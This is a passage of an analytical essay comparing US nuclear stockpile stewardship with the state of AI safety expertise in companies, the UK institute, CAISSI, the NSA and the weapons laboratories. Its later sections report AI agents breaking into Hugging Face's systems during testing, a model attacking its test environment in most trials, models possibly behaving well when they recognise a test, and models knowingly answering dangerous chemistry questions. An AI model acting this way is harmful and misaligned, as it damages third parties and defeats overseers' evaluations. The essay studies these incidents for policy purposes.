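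NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, wants this shift toward production to continue. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), he told a House subcommittee that NNSA would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organization. The 2027 request also dropped the separate $100 million budget line for academic programs, which support university research that the laboratories recruit from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), House appropriators called this a realignment and said they expected NNSA to maintain "a strong pipeline of technical talent." They also proposed $22.1 billion for weapons in 2027, about a fifth less than NNSA wanted.

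### The bargain over the test ban

The laboratories had long opposed a ban on testing, and during the treaty negotiations their directors tried to keep some tests. Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, recalled that they asked to be allowed explosions of less than one kiloton to check that the first stage of a weapon worked. *Keeping Nuclear Testing on the Table* (Spring and Dodge, 2013), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites his account. In August 1995, President Clinton decided to support a ban on explosions of any size, and announced that the directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons through stewardship.

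Clinton had little hope of winning Senate votes for a treaty that the laboratory directors opposed, and the directors needed an expensive program that only the President and Congress could give them. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he thought the laboratories could keep from fooling themselves about how good they were if they had the new facilities, but that without the facilities there was "not a chance in hell." This may have been an honest technical judgment, but it also made the laboratories' support for the ban depend on money.

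Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate in 1997 with six promises, called safeguards. The government would run the stewardship program, maintain modern weapons laboratories, keep the ability to resume testing, improve its detection of other countries' tests, and improve its intelligence on their nuclear programs. For the sixth, he repeated his 1995 promise that he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if a critical weapon required it.

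Pentagon officials worried most about this last promise. They feared that if the annual assessment found a serious problem, no president would accept the political consequences of testing. Victor Reis thought the safeguards addressed this fear, but he complained that the Senate never debated them alongside the treaty and blamed the treaty's defeat on that.

The opponents had a better reason than Reis's explanation suggests. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, argued that confidence in the weapons was already slipping and that stewardship would not be mature until about 2010. Nobody could say how far confidence would have fallen by then. Scowcroft, Kissinger and Deutch similarly called the program too immature to judge. In October 1999 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) was late and over budget, DARHT was just starting to operate with one of its two beams, and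 the computer the planners wanted was six years away. Reis and colleagues later conceded that the Senate's skepticism was "arguably justified" at the time.

The laboratories kept the funding they had gained in the bargain even though the treaty was defeated. The House had just tried to cut $600 million from the program, and a senior Republican aide doubted that Congress would go on paying for something "cast into such doubt," but Congress did. A decade later, while the Senate was considering New START, an arms reduction treaty with Russia, President Obama made a similar offer, promising more than $85 billion over ten years for the weapons account. The Senate approved the treaty. Spring and Dodge complain that his promises did not last through the treaty's first year, but by the 2020s Congress was spending more than $85 billion in five years.

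### Would inspection and spare parts have been enough?

Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, argued for a cheaper approach in a 1987 report to Congress, while the laboratories were still testing. The warheads in the stockpile had already passed nuclear tests. Inspectors could take some of them apart every year, and factories could remake any worn part to the original specification. Most parts of a warhead are not nuclear, and engineers can test those as often as they like. The greatest danger came from changing the nuclear parts, so the safest policy was to change them as little as possible.

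Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb device, also believed that the country could maintain its weapons by remaking them, and he supported the test ban. Later advocates called this approach curatorship, because the laboratories would look after old weapons much as a museum looks after its collection.

Kidder and his opponents disagreed about what had happened during the previous US testing moratorium, from 1958 to 1961. According to a source that Spring and Dodge quote, 4 of the 24 weapon designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. Kidder responded to such evidence by arguing that the military had accepted some of those weapons before the laboratories had tested them thoroughly. A mature design with a full test history would be much less likely to have an undetected fault of this kind.

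Livermore sent Congress a rebuttal the same year. George Miller, who later helped plan stewardship and became Livermore's director, co-wrote it. Miller still defends stewardship, but he has since come close to Kidder's view, arguing that most such faults date from the early years of the modern stockpile.

Fogbank is the best evidence against curatorship. Y-12 did what the curators recommended and tried to remake an old material in the old way, but failed at first. A laboratory can follow a specification and still get the wrong result if the specification leaves something out, and it then needs people who can tell whether the difference matters.

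The research on plutonium aging is also evidence against the view that a smaller program would have been enough. Curators could have inspected old pits, but not an 85-year-old pit, because none existed. Without the research, a cautious government might have started replacing pits decades ago, which would have required a new factory.

But the critics were right that the program was weakest in production. The country lost skills mainly in the factories, which curatorship would have kept busy. In 2000 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by 2005 the weapons complex would have less than a quarter of the floor space it had in 1985. Williams now blames "decades of underinvestment in production facilities" for the loss of critical capabilities. If the government had spent somewhat less on lasers and more on Y-12, it might have avoided the Fogbank delay. It would still have needed weapons scientists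 to judge the remade parts, so curatorship could probably have replaced some of the stewardship program but not all of it.

In the late 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that followed the weapons program closely, raised a different objection, arguing that the new machines and simulations would let the laboratories keep designing weapons under a treaty meant to stop the development of new ones.

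This prediction has largely come true. By early 2000 the laboratories had adapted an old warhead into the B61-11, a bomb that penetrates the ground before exploding, without a nuclear test. Ernest Moniz, then the under secretary of energy, cited it as proof that stewardship could "meet new military requirements." In 2025 NNSA set up a team to demonstrate new kinds of weapon within two years and deliver them to the military within another two. The 2027 budget request includes $100 million for a "futures program" that appears to cover three new designs, according to *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang 2026). One is probably a bomb for destroying deeply buried targets.

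Some of this may also involve smaller weapons. In 2003 Congress repealed its 1993 ban on low-yield weapons research. Senators Markey and Merkley have asked the Pentagon for a classified briefing on any plans for new tactical weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*.

Whether this is a fault depends on what one wanted from stewardship. Congress had put weapons design first on its list of skills to preserve, so the program did what the law required. A person who can tell whether an old design still works also knows most of what is needed to propose a new one, so it would have been hard to preserve only the first ability. AI safety researchers who look for dangerous capabilities face a similar overlap.

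### Did confidence decay without tests?

The best argument for testing comes from David Sharp, a chief scientist at Los Alamos, whom Spring and Dodge quote. He wrote that people should trust a simulation only when it has a record of correct predictions. For a nuclear weapon, those must be predictions of nuclear explosions, so the laboratories cannot build such a record without testing, however good their computers are. Old test results cannot replace new tests, because the instruments of the time recorded too little detail to check today's models.

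Sharp was right that nothing else provides this record, since NIF and DARHT reproduce only parts of an explosion. A Los Alamos scientist compared the work to crossing an obstacle course in the dark after a single flash of lightning. Mistakes also became more serious as the stockpile shrank. By 2000 the country relied on seven main types of weapon instead of 24, so a fault in one type would affect a much larger share of the arsenal.

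This does not mean that confidence has to collapse. Schlesinger expected it to keep falling until at least 2010. The simulations have improved since then. The laboratories may be overconfident, as Miller himself worries, but in more than thirty years they have not reached the point that advocates of testing feared, where they could no longer vouch for a weapon.

Many of the people who say stewardship has succeeded built or ran it. Reis led its design and wrote *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* with two NNSA employees. Miller was on the 1993 team. Moniz led the Energy Department's review of the program after the treaty's defeat and said before the review ended that the program was "already working." In 2025, as head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he called testing unnecessary, unwise and unwelcome in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks*. Their knowledge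 makes their views worth hearing, but they would find it hard to say that their life's work had failed.

Reis and colleagues cite one outside assessment, from a panel Congress appointed to study how the government runs the weapons complex. The panel said in 2014 that stewardship had succeeded "in sustaining confidence" in the deterrent. But a panel can tell whether officials are confident much more easily than whether their confidence is justified.

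Trump's own appointees are more useful sources, because they had little to gain by contradicting a president who wanted to test. David Beck, now NNSA's deputy administrator for defense programs, said at his 2025 confirmation hearing that he knew of no technical reason for a nuclear test, according to Exchange Monitor. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators in May 2026 that there was "not a need for explosive testing" (Salem 2026, *Wright*).

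Advocates of testing may have a stronger case in the future than they had in the past. The trouble after 1961 came largely from new weapons that had not been fully tested. The United States avoided that situation for three decades by keeping its old designs, but NNSA now wants to field new ones quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts expect new warheads to lead to demands for tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, has said that most new designs would need tests of only one to ten kilotons. He still opposes a return to testing because he thinks China and Russia would learn more from it than the United States, which has done far more tests than China and has better computers than either country.

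### How other countries managed

Russia, France and Britain also stopped testing in the 1990s, and they spent much less than the United States.

Russia came closest to losing its experts altogether. The Soviet Union held its last acknowledged test in October 1990 and broke up the next year. Its two weapons institutes, in the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk, often could not pay their staff. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director at Snezhinsk, killed himself after months of unpaid wages. Fearing that weapons scientists might sell their skills abroad, the United States and other countries paid thousands of them to do civilian research.

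Both institutes survived, and Russia still makes nuclear weapons. The main reason may be that its factories never stopped. Soviet warheads had short service lives, so the factories had to keep rebuilding them, which kept the necessary skills in use. By 2000 the United States was the only established nuclear power that had stopped making new weapons.

Russia's experience is therefore the closest thing to a trial of curatorship, and it suggests that steady production can preserve a good deal of expertise on a small budget. It is a poor trial, though, partly because outsiders do not know how reliable Russian warheads are. The US government has also said since 2019 that Russia conducted experiments that released some nuclear energy, which Russia denies. If the accusation is true, Russian designers have had a source of evidence that American designers gave up. Many Russian designers also stayed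 in their jobs partly because they had nowhere else to go, whereas an unpaid physicist at Livermore could have looked for work in nearby Silicon Valley.

France stopped testing later and prepared for it. It carried out its last six tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to check a "robust" type of warhead with larger margins for error, and then closed its test site in the Pacific. French scientists relied on simulation to finish new warheads based on the robust design. These entered service on aircraft around 2009 and on submarines several years later.

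The United States could perhaps have done something similar with the 15 tests that Clinton chose not to use. The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a later attempt to get the same larger margins without testing. But France still built expensive machines of its own, with a giant laser near Bordeaux, an X-ray facility for mock implosions, and a series of supercomputers. Its weapons scientists may have wanted what the Americans had, but the choice suggests that even a country with recent tests and a design with large margins thought these tools were worth buying.

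Britain's warhead program is smaller partly because larger programs elsewhere help support it, so it is weaker evidence of how little a country can spend. Britain had tested its weapons in Nevada for decades, most recently in November 1991, so the American moratorium ended British testing too. It has its own laser and weapons laboratory, but it also exchanges weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement and shares the French X-ray facility.

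### What the gap in submarine design cost

British submarines are a clearer example of what happens when designers have nothing to design. Britain designed its Vanguard-class missile submarines in the 1980s and did not order its next class, the Astute attack submarines, until 1997. By then many experienced designers and shipyard workers had left. The government had also cut its own submarine staff and given the contractor more responsibility, while the shipyard was trying to use new computer design software.

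By 2009 the first three boats were 57 months late and about £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget. The shipyard had to bring in engineers from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, to get the design moving again. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute that studied the program, blamed the long gap and the government's loss of expertise. They had already advised the US Navy to avoid the same mistake by starting its next submarine early and stretching out the design work, or by employing more designers than it needed at the time.

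Astute does not prove that keeping experts is always cheaper than replacing them. Britain paid £1.35 billion once, while the United States planned to spend $4 billion to $5 billion every year on stewardship. If the only purpose had been to design another warhead one day, the American government might have done better to let some skills lapse and pay for the delay, as it did with Fogbank.

The better justification for stewardship is that the government could not risk a period without people able to judge its weapons. The Royal Navy could keep its old submarines at sea for a few more years while the shipyard relearned how to build new ones, but the President needs somebody to say every year whether the existing weapons work, and a wrong answer might not be discovered until a war. Britain also had an ally that could lend it experienced submarine designers. The United States could have asked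 for British advice on nuclear weapons, but no ally had enough designers to replace the American ones.

### Has the United States gone back to testing?

On October 29, 2025, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War, his name for the Defense Department, "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. He said the process would begin immediately (Losey 2025, in *Experts*). A few days later, he said in a television interview that Russia and China were secretly testing underground and that he did not want the United States to be the only country that did not test.

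His officials explained the order differently. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said two days later that resuming testing was a "very responsible" way to make sure the weapons worked. On November 2 Wright said the government was planning tests of the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion. Moniz pointed out that Trump had given the job to the Pentagon, which tests missiles and bombers, rather than to the Energy Department, which would run a nuclear test. But the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing, noted that the White House had not confirmed Wright's explanation.

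The government has since accused China of carrying out very small nuclear tests. A State Department official made the charge in February 2026, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), and Williams repeated it in April. China and Russia may interpret the ban less strictly than the United States does, so all three countries could claim to observe a moratorium while doing different things. If Trump meant to match what his officials accuse China of doing, he may have had in mind explosions much smaller than the old tests. Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA under President Biden, said that such small tests would add information but that stewardship did not need them.

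American practice has changed little. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) noted that the 2027 budget request contained no separate item for nuclear testing. That is not conclusive, because NNSA has paid for test readiness out of its other programs since 2010. At the hearing in May 2026, Wright and Williams both said that the President could still choose to test for other reasons. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked NNSA for a briefing on how ready it is to test.

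On September 30, 2026, crews in Nevada set off a large chemical explosive in a cavity about 300 meters underground, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. A country can hide a small nuclear test in a cavity because the empty space around the bomb weakens the shock that reaches distant instruments. NNSA wanted the data so that it could detect such tests, though the explosion might have looked like a step toward testing. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the experiment with the accusations against China. By collecting the data, the United States was carrying out one of the safeguards that Clinton had offered the Senate for a treaty it had rejected.

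If Trump ordered a nuclear explosion, NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a full test, or six to ten months for a simple one, according to Exchange Monitor. *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, casts doubt on whether even a few months would be enough. A quick test would probably have few instruments, so the laboratories would learn little from it beyond whether one warhead exploded.

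## Who holds AI safety expertise today, and how secure is it?

By 1992 the effects of nuclear weapons were well known, and Congress wanted to keep the people who understood the weapons. Events in 2026 showed that dangerous AI systems also already exist, though people often discuss AI safety as if experts still had time to prepare for them. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which it reserves for models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. On September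 3, OpenAI released Astra with added protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

Most of the people who can find, measure and reduce the dangers of AI models probably work for the companies that build them. Others work in universities, nonprofit groups, a British government institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the weapons laboratories.

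### Inside the companies

An AI company sees a new model before anyone else does. Its safety staff can examine the model during training, read the records of what its agents did, and change the training when something goes wrong. Outsiders can do only some of this, and only with the company's permission.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly, and expanded its monitoring. Its researchers also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the figures do not describe normal use.

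Few outsiders could have done this work so soon, because OpenAI had the models and the records. But OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical," led the evaluation, and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. The weapons laboratories' directors are in much the same position when they vouch for warheads, but Congress requires them to appoint red teams with outside members, and no such rule applied to Astra. Unlike a warhead, a model may also behave well because it has recognized a test, which makes it harder to evaluate.

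OpenAI invited outsiders to study the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study dangerous behavior in AI systems, published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Many of the key events happened that week, but with that limit the investigators could not tell the public whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

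Expertise inside a company lasts as long as its managers want to pay for it. In 2024 OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which it had formed less than a year earlier to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic, a rival company, so his skill stayed in the field. Weapons designers had fewer possible employers, since someone who left Los Alamos could go only to Livermore. Having several employers gives AI safety some protection if one company drops the work, but much less if a fall in investment forces all the companies to cut back at once.

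### A small, young profession

Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety researchers. About 300 people worked full time on technical research at organizations known for AI safety in 2022, and about 600 did by 2025. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The real totals are higher, because these figures leave out many Chinese groups and many people at universities and companies who study the reliability or security of AI without calling it AI safety.

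Even so, the rough doubling suggests that about half of the technical researchers in 2025 had been in the field for three years or less. A weapons designer with three years' experience was still an apprentice. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the newcomers had done related work in computer science and the systems they study are themselves new. In 1999 the Chiles Commission found that most nuclear designers were over 50. By contrast, few AI safety researchers are about to retire. They are more likely to leave for better-paid work on making AI more capable, which uses many of the same skills.

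The outside groups are very small. In 2025 METR had about 30 people and Redwood about 10. These two organizations investigated one of the most serious AI incidents so far alongside their other work.

Universities train most new researchers, but their safety groups rarely have more than 20 people and often depend on one professor. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which helped start the field, closed in 2024 after 19 years. An alignment research group at New York University closed the same year, and its leader, Sam Bowman, works at Anthropic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups, has turned from technical research to advocacy. These groups' papers are still available, but a team whose members have learned to criticize one another's work is hard to reassemble.

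Little public information exists about pay. A job advertisement for the British institute, copied by Jobs Radar, lists most offers at £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $87,000 to $195,000), including an allowance for technical skill. The institute also pays a pension contribution of about 29 percent of base salary. It advertised the job outside the government's usual pay scale for technology staff, the kind of freedom the Chiles Commission wanted for the weapons laboratories. AI companies generally pay experienced researchers much more and also give them shares.

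### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is the strongest government body in the field. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million (about $89 million) a year. It tests leading models before their release, publishes many of its testing tools for other researchers to use, and gives grants to outside researchers. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

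The leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute gained their expertise elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Hiring such people made the institute competent within a few years of its founding in 2023, which would have been impossible if it had needed to train them from scratch. The institute also depends on the companies continuing to develop such people and letting some of them leave.

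The British government has been increasing its funding quickly. The institute received £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), or $161 million by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spread that over five years, the increase alone would come to about three times CAISSI's annual budget each year. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

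Britain will also spend £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's contribution. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but a government that relies on them may find it awkward to criticize the companies.

The AI Security Institute depends on the companies' cooperation for early access to models. A company that disliked its findings could quietly delay or narrow that access. So far the institute has continued to publish. On October 23, 2026, it released a study of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted an unauthorized attack. Earlier that month, it had described changes to the security of its own testing systems and the work that remained.

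### CAISSI's bad year

The American counterpart, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give NIST major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests, and not every leading company had one. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in the autumn of 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

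CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8. Livermore spends that much in a little over a day. $10 million would cover about 50 salaries at the top of the British institute's usual pay range, with nothing left for pensions, offices or computers.

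| Institution | Staff | Yearly budget | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million (about $89 million) | Interim director |
| CAISSI | Very small | $10 million | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Lawrence Livermore, for all its work | About 9,000 | Over $3.25 billion | Permanent director |

In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has run both NIST and CAISI. An acting director with another full-time job can keep the center open but has less time to recruit skilled people or defend an unwelcome finding.

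The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies don't usually lobby for a bigger budget for the office that tests their products. OpenAI may think that good government testing is useful, though a company might also prefer a federal center that can't punish it over stricter laws.

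Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, so much about the arrangement remains unclear. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

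The weapons laboratories' directors report to the President every year, and in Britain the institute's chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so reporting to the White House is not a problem in itself. But US law requires officials to pass on the directors' reports unaltered and send them to Congress. CAISI's new arrangement is informal, and the center no longer publishes the reports that would let outsiders notice a change in its conclusions.

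The center's scientists are still working. In late October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with the center. Its 600 chemistry questions are ones that either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm might ask. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best got about 67 percent. More worryingly, models often recognized that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

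Scale and the center worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which the weapons laboratories also used to seek partnerships with carmakers in the early 1990s. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale provided much of the capacity to build the test. Scale's head of policy said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects. This is a sensible way for a small agency to do more than its own staff could. But Scale now has some of the skill, and if the center's staff who worked with its researchers leave, the government may no longer be able to tell whether the next test is a good one.

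President Trump has since created a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, and on October 4 he chose four officials to lead it, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no authority in statute. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. In September he persuaded leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and asked them for "tremendous self-policing," but his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. CAISSI would be a natural choice for that job if it had the staff.

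### The NSA and its secret benchmarks

The administration had already given the most sensitive testing to another part of the government. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a way of assessing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. NIST, and therefore CAISSI, has only a consulting role. The process has four steps:

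1. A company may ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model."
2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks and compares the result with a threshold.
3. If the model is over the threshold, the company may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The company and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

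Every step is voluntary for the company. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory license or approval for new models.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. As the main remedy, Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors.

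The order is slightly less clear than Liu suggests. It directs several agencies to develop the benchmarks and determine the threshold, then adds that the NSA's director shall make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, this gives the director the power to set the threshold but leaves open who applies it to a particular model. Liu's reading is the natural one, since the NSA will know the benchmarks best, but the ambiguity could leave a company that disagrees with a decision unsure whom to ask for a review.

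Some secrecy is justified. A published test can end up in training data, and the next model may then do well by remembering the answers. Secret benchmarks avoid this, and they also keep attackers from learning which skills the government fears most. Secrecy still allows independent checks by people with security clearances. The nuclear weapons program is at least as secret and has several such checks.

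An outside check is more important because the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting flaws in software. If a model is very good at finding such flaws, the NSA might want to use it as well as having to judge it.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on money that agencies already have. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be narrow, and the review may be too short to find every risk. The administration has also gone beyond voluntary measures by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

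The benchmarks cover only hacking. The order sets up no similar process for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or for agents that ignore their instructions. The NSA may become very good at measuring one danger while CAISSI, which has the broader task, loses the people who could measure the others.

### What the weapons laboratories do

An AI company cannot easily test by itself whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the people who can recognize a dangerous answer have security clearances and most of them work for the weapons program. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and Department of Energy laboratories on a filter that flags dangerous nuclear conversations with its models. Nuclear risk is probably the area of AI safety in which the weapons laboratories are hardest to replace.

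The laboratories' directors see a wider role for them. At an event that OpenAI hosted in June 2026 and published as *Building the Future of AI* (2026), Kim Budil of Livermore said that the laboratories use AI in their own research and also study how people might misuse it. She said they know the threats and can suggest reasonable protections without slowing innovation. One of the directors added that laboratory scientists do not believe a simulation until they have convinced themselves it is right, and that AI makes this checking more valuable because people understand so poorly how a model reaches its conclusions.

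Some of the people who assess warheads now work on AI. Don Haynes, who leads the national security AI office at Los Alamos, joined the laboratory in 2003 to help certify the refurbished W76 warhead. He served for seven years on Livermore's red team for the annual assessment and has just finished his fourth year as chairman of the Los Alamos red team. He has spent years looking for weak arguments in other people's claims that a warhead will work. But explaining why an AI agent ignored its instructions takes different knowledge, and the companies and the British institute have much more of it than the weapons laboratories do.

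The government is getting the laboratories and the AI companies to work more closely together. A 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million for its laboratories to build AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and Sandia is developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the energy secretary, the NSA's director and others to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. These arrangements are separate from the Genesis Mission's science projects, though some of the same companies take part in both.

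Jacob Wentz, who wrote the CSIS analysis, worries about the security of these partnerships. The laboratories keep classified weapons data on networks with no outside connection, but much of the supporting work, such as preparing data and training models, happens on less protected systems. A spy who wanted only a company's AI model might also find information about nuclear research. The US government might mistake the theft for an attempt to spy on its nuclear weapons, and respond far more strongly than it would to ordinary industrial espionage.

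Sharing data with more partners also gives attackers more places to try, and they will choose the weakest. Wentz gives the example of the Chinese group Silk Typhoon, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data from its targets. This is firmer evidence than the scenario of a misread theft, for which he cites no actual case. Wentz has only human intruders in mind, but since July 2026 the laboratories have also had to consider that an AI agent might try to get out of the system on which they are testing it.

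At the June event, Thom Mason of Los Alamos described a slower danger. He said AI tools are extremely useful to people who know what they are doing, and the laboratories have many such people. But he did not know how the country would train their successors once AI could easily answer every question on a doctoral exam. "The only way you learn physics is by doing the damn problems," he said, and students who can avoid them will not learn.

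## Which parts of stockpile stewardship would carry over to AI safety?

Many people have compared AI with nuclear weapons, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of whether the methods that kept weapons designers competent would do the same for AI safety researchers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover deterrence, treaties and international agencies, the regulation of nuclear power, and the first attempts to control atomic energy, but Hatz describes none about stockpile stewardship. This is fairly weak evidence of a gap, because the search terms Hatz lists, such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation," could easily miss a paper about keeping experts in practice.

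The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) comes closest, proposing an independent research institution with a long time horizon and citing the RAND Corporation's role in nuclear strategy. But RAND's analysts studied how to deter a nuclear war, while the laboratories had to keep people who could judge a particular device. Anyone comparing AI safety with the laboratories therefore has to reason from the two histories. Hatz points out that such a comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because it helps to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

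### Where the two fields differ

According to Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, the weapons laboratories began stewardship with the records of 1,054 tests, more than half of the roughly 2,000 that all countries had carried out. AI safety also has records, including test results, logs of what agents did, and reports on incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. These are better in one respect, because an evaluator can run the same model a thousand times and measure how often it misbehaves, while weapons designers destroyed the device in every test and never had enough tests of one weapon to calculate its reliability.

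Nuclear test results stay relevant for much longer than AI safety test results. The physics of plutonium has not changed since 1970, so a test from that year can still show that a computer program is wrong. A safety test from 2023 mostly describes a model that few people still use. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, shows how quickly AI systems change. In July 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo outperformed 43 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In 2025 a newer OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent. Most virologists surveyed had not expected a model to surpass a top team until after 2030.

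The laboratories also had fixed designs. Victor Reis, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, recalls helping them prepare for a future in which "they wouldn't be designing new weapons but rather maintaining old ones." The closest equivalent in AI is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone can copy the weights, which do not age as plutonium pits do, and nobody can withdraw them, so people who know the model's weaknesses may be useful for years. But these models are rarely the most capable ones, and companies replace their best models every few months.

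Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work or have worked with Los Alamos, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that military planning assumes science and weapons programs advance at compatible speeds. They write that AI will break this assumption. Even a modest change to a warhead usually takes a decade.

Another difference is the role of private employers in AI. The contractors that run the weapons laboratories can lawfully do weapons work only for the government, which is why Congress could order that their skills be preserved in a single section of a 1993 law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that AI differs from nuclear weapons and space exploration in its lack of state involvement. Egan and colleagues call AI risk a public problem "in private hands."

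The government must also compete with AI companies for staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the government's pay cap, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. Los Alamos lost physicists to Silicon Valley too, but no private company could offer them the same work for more money.

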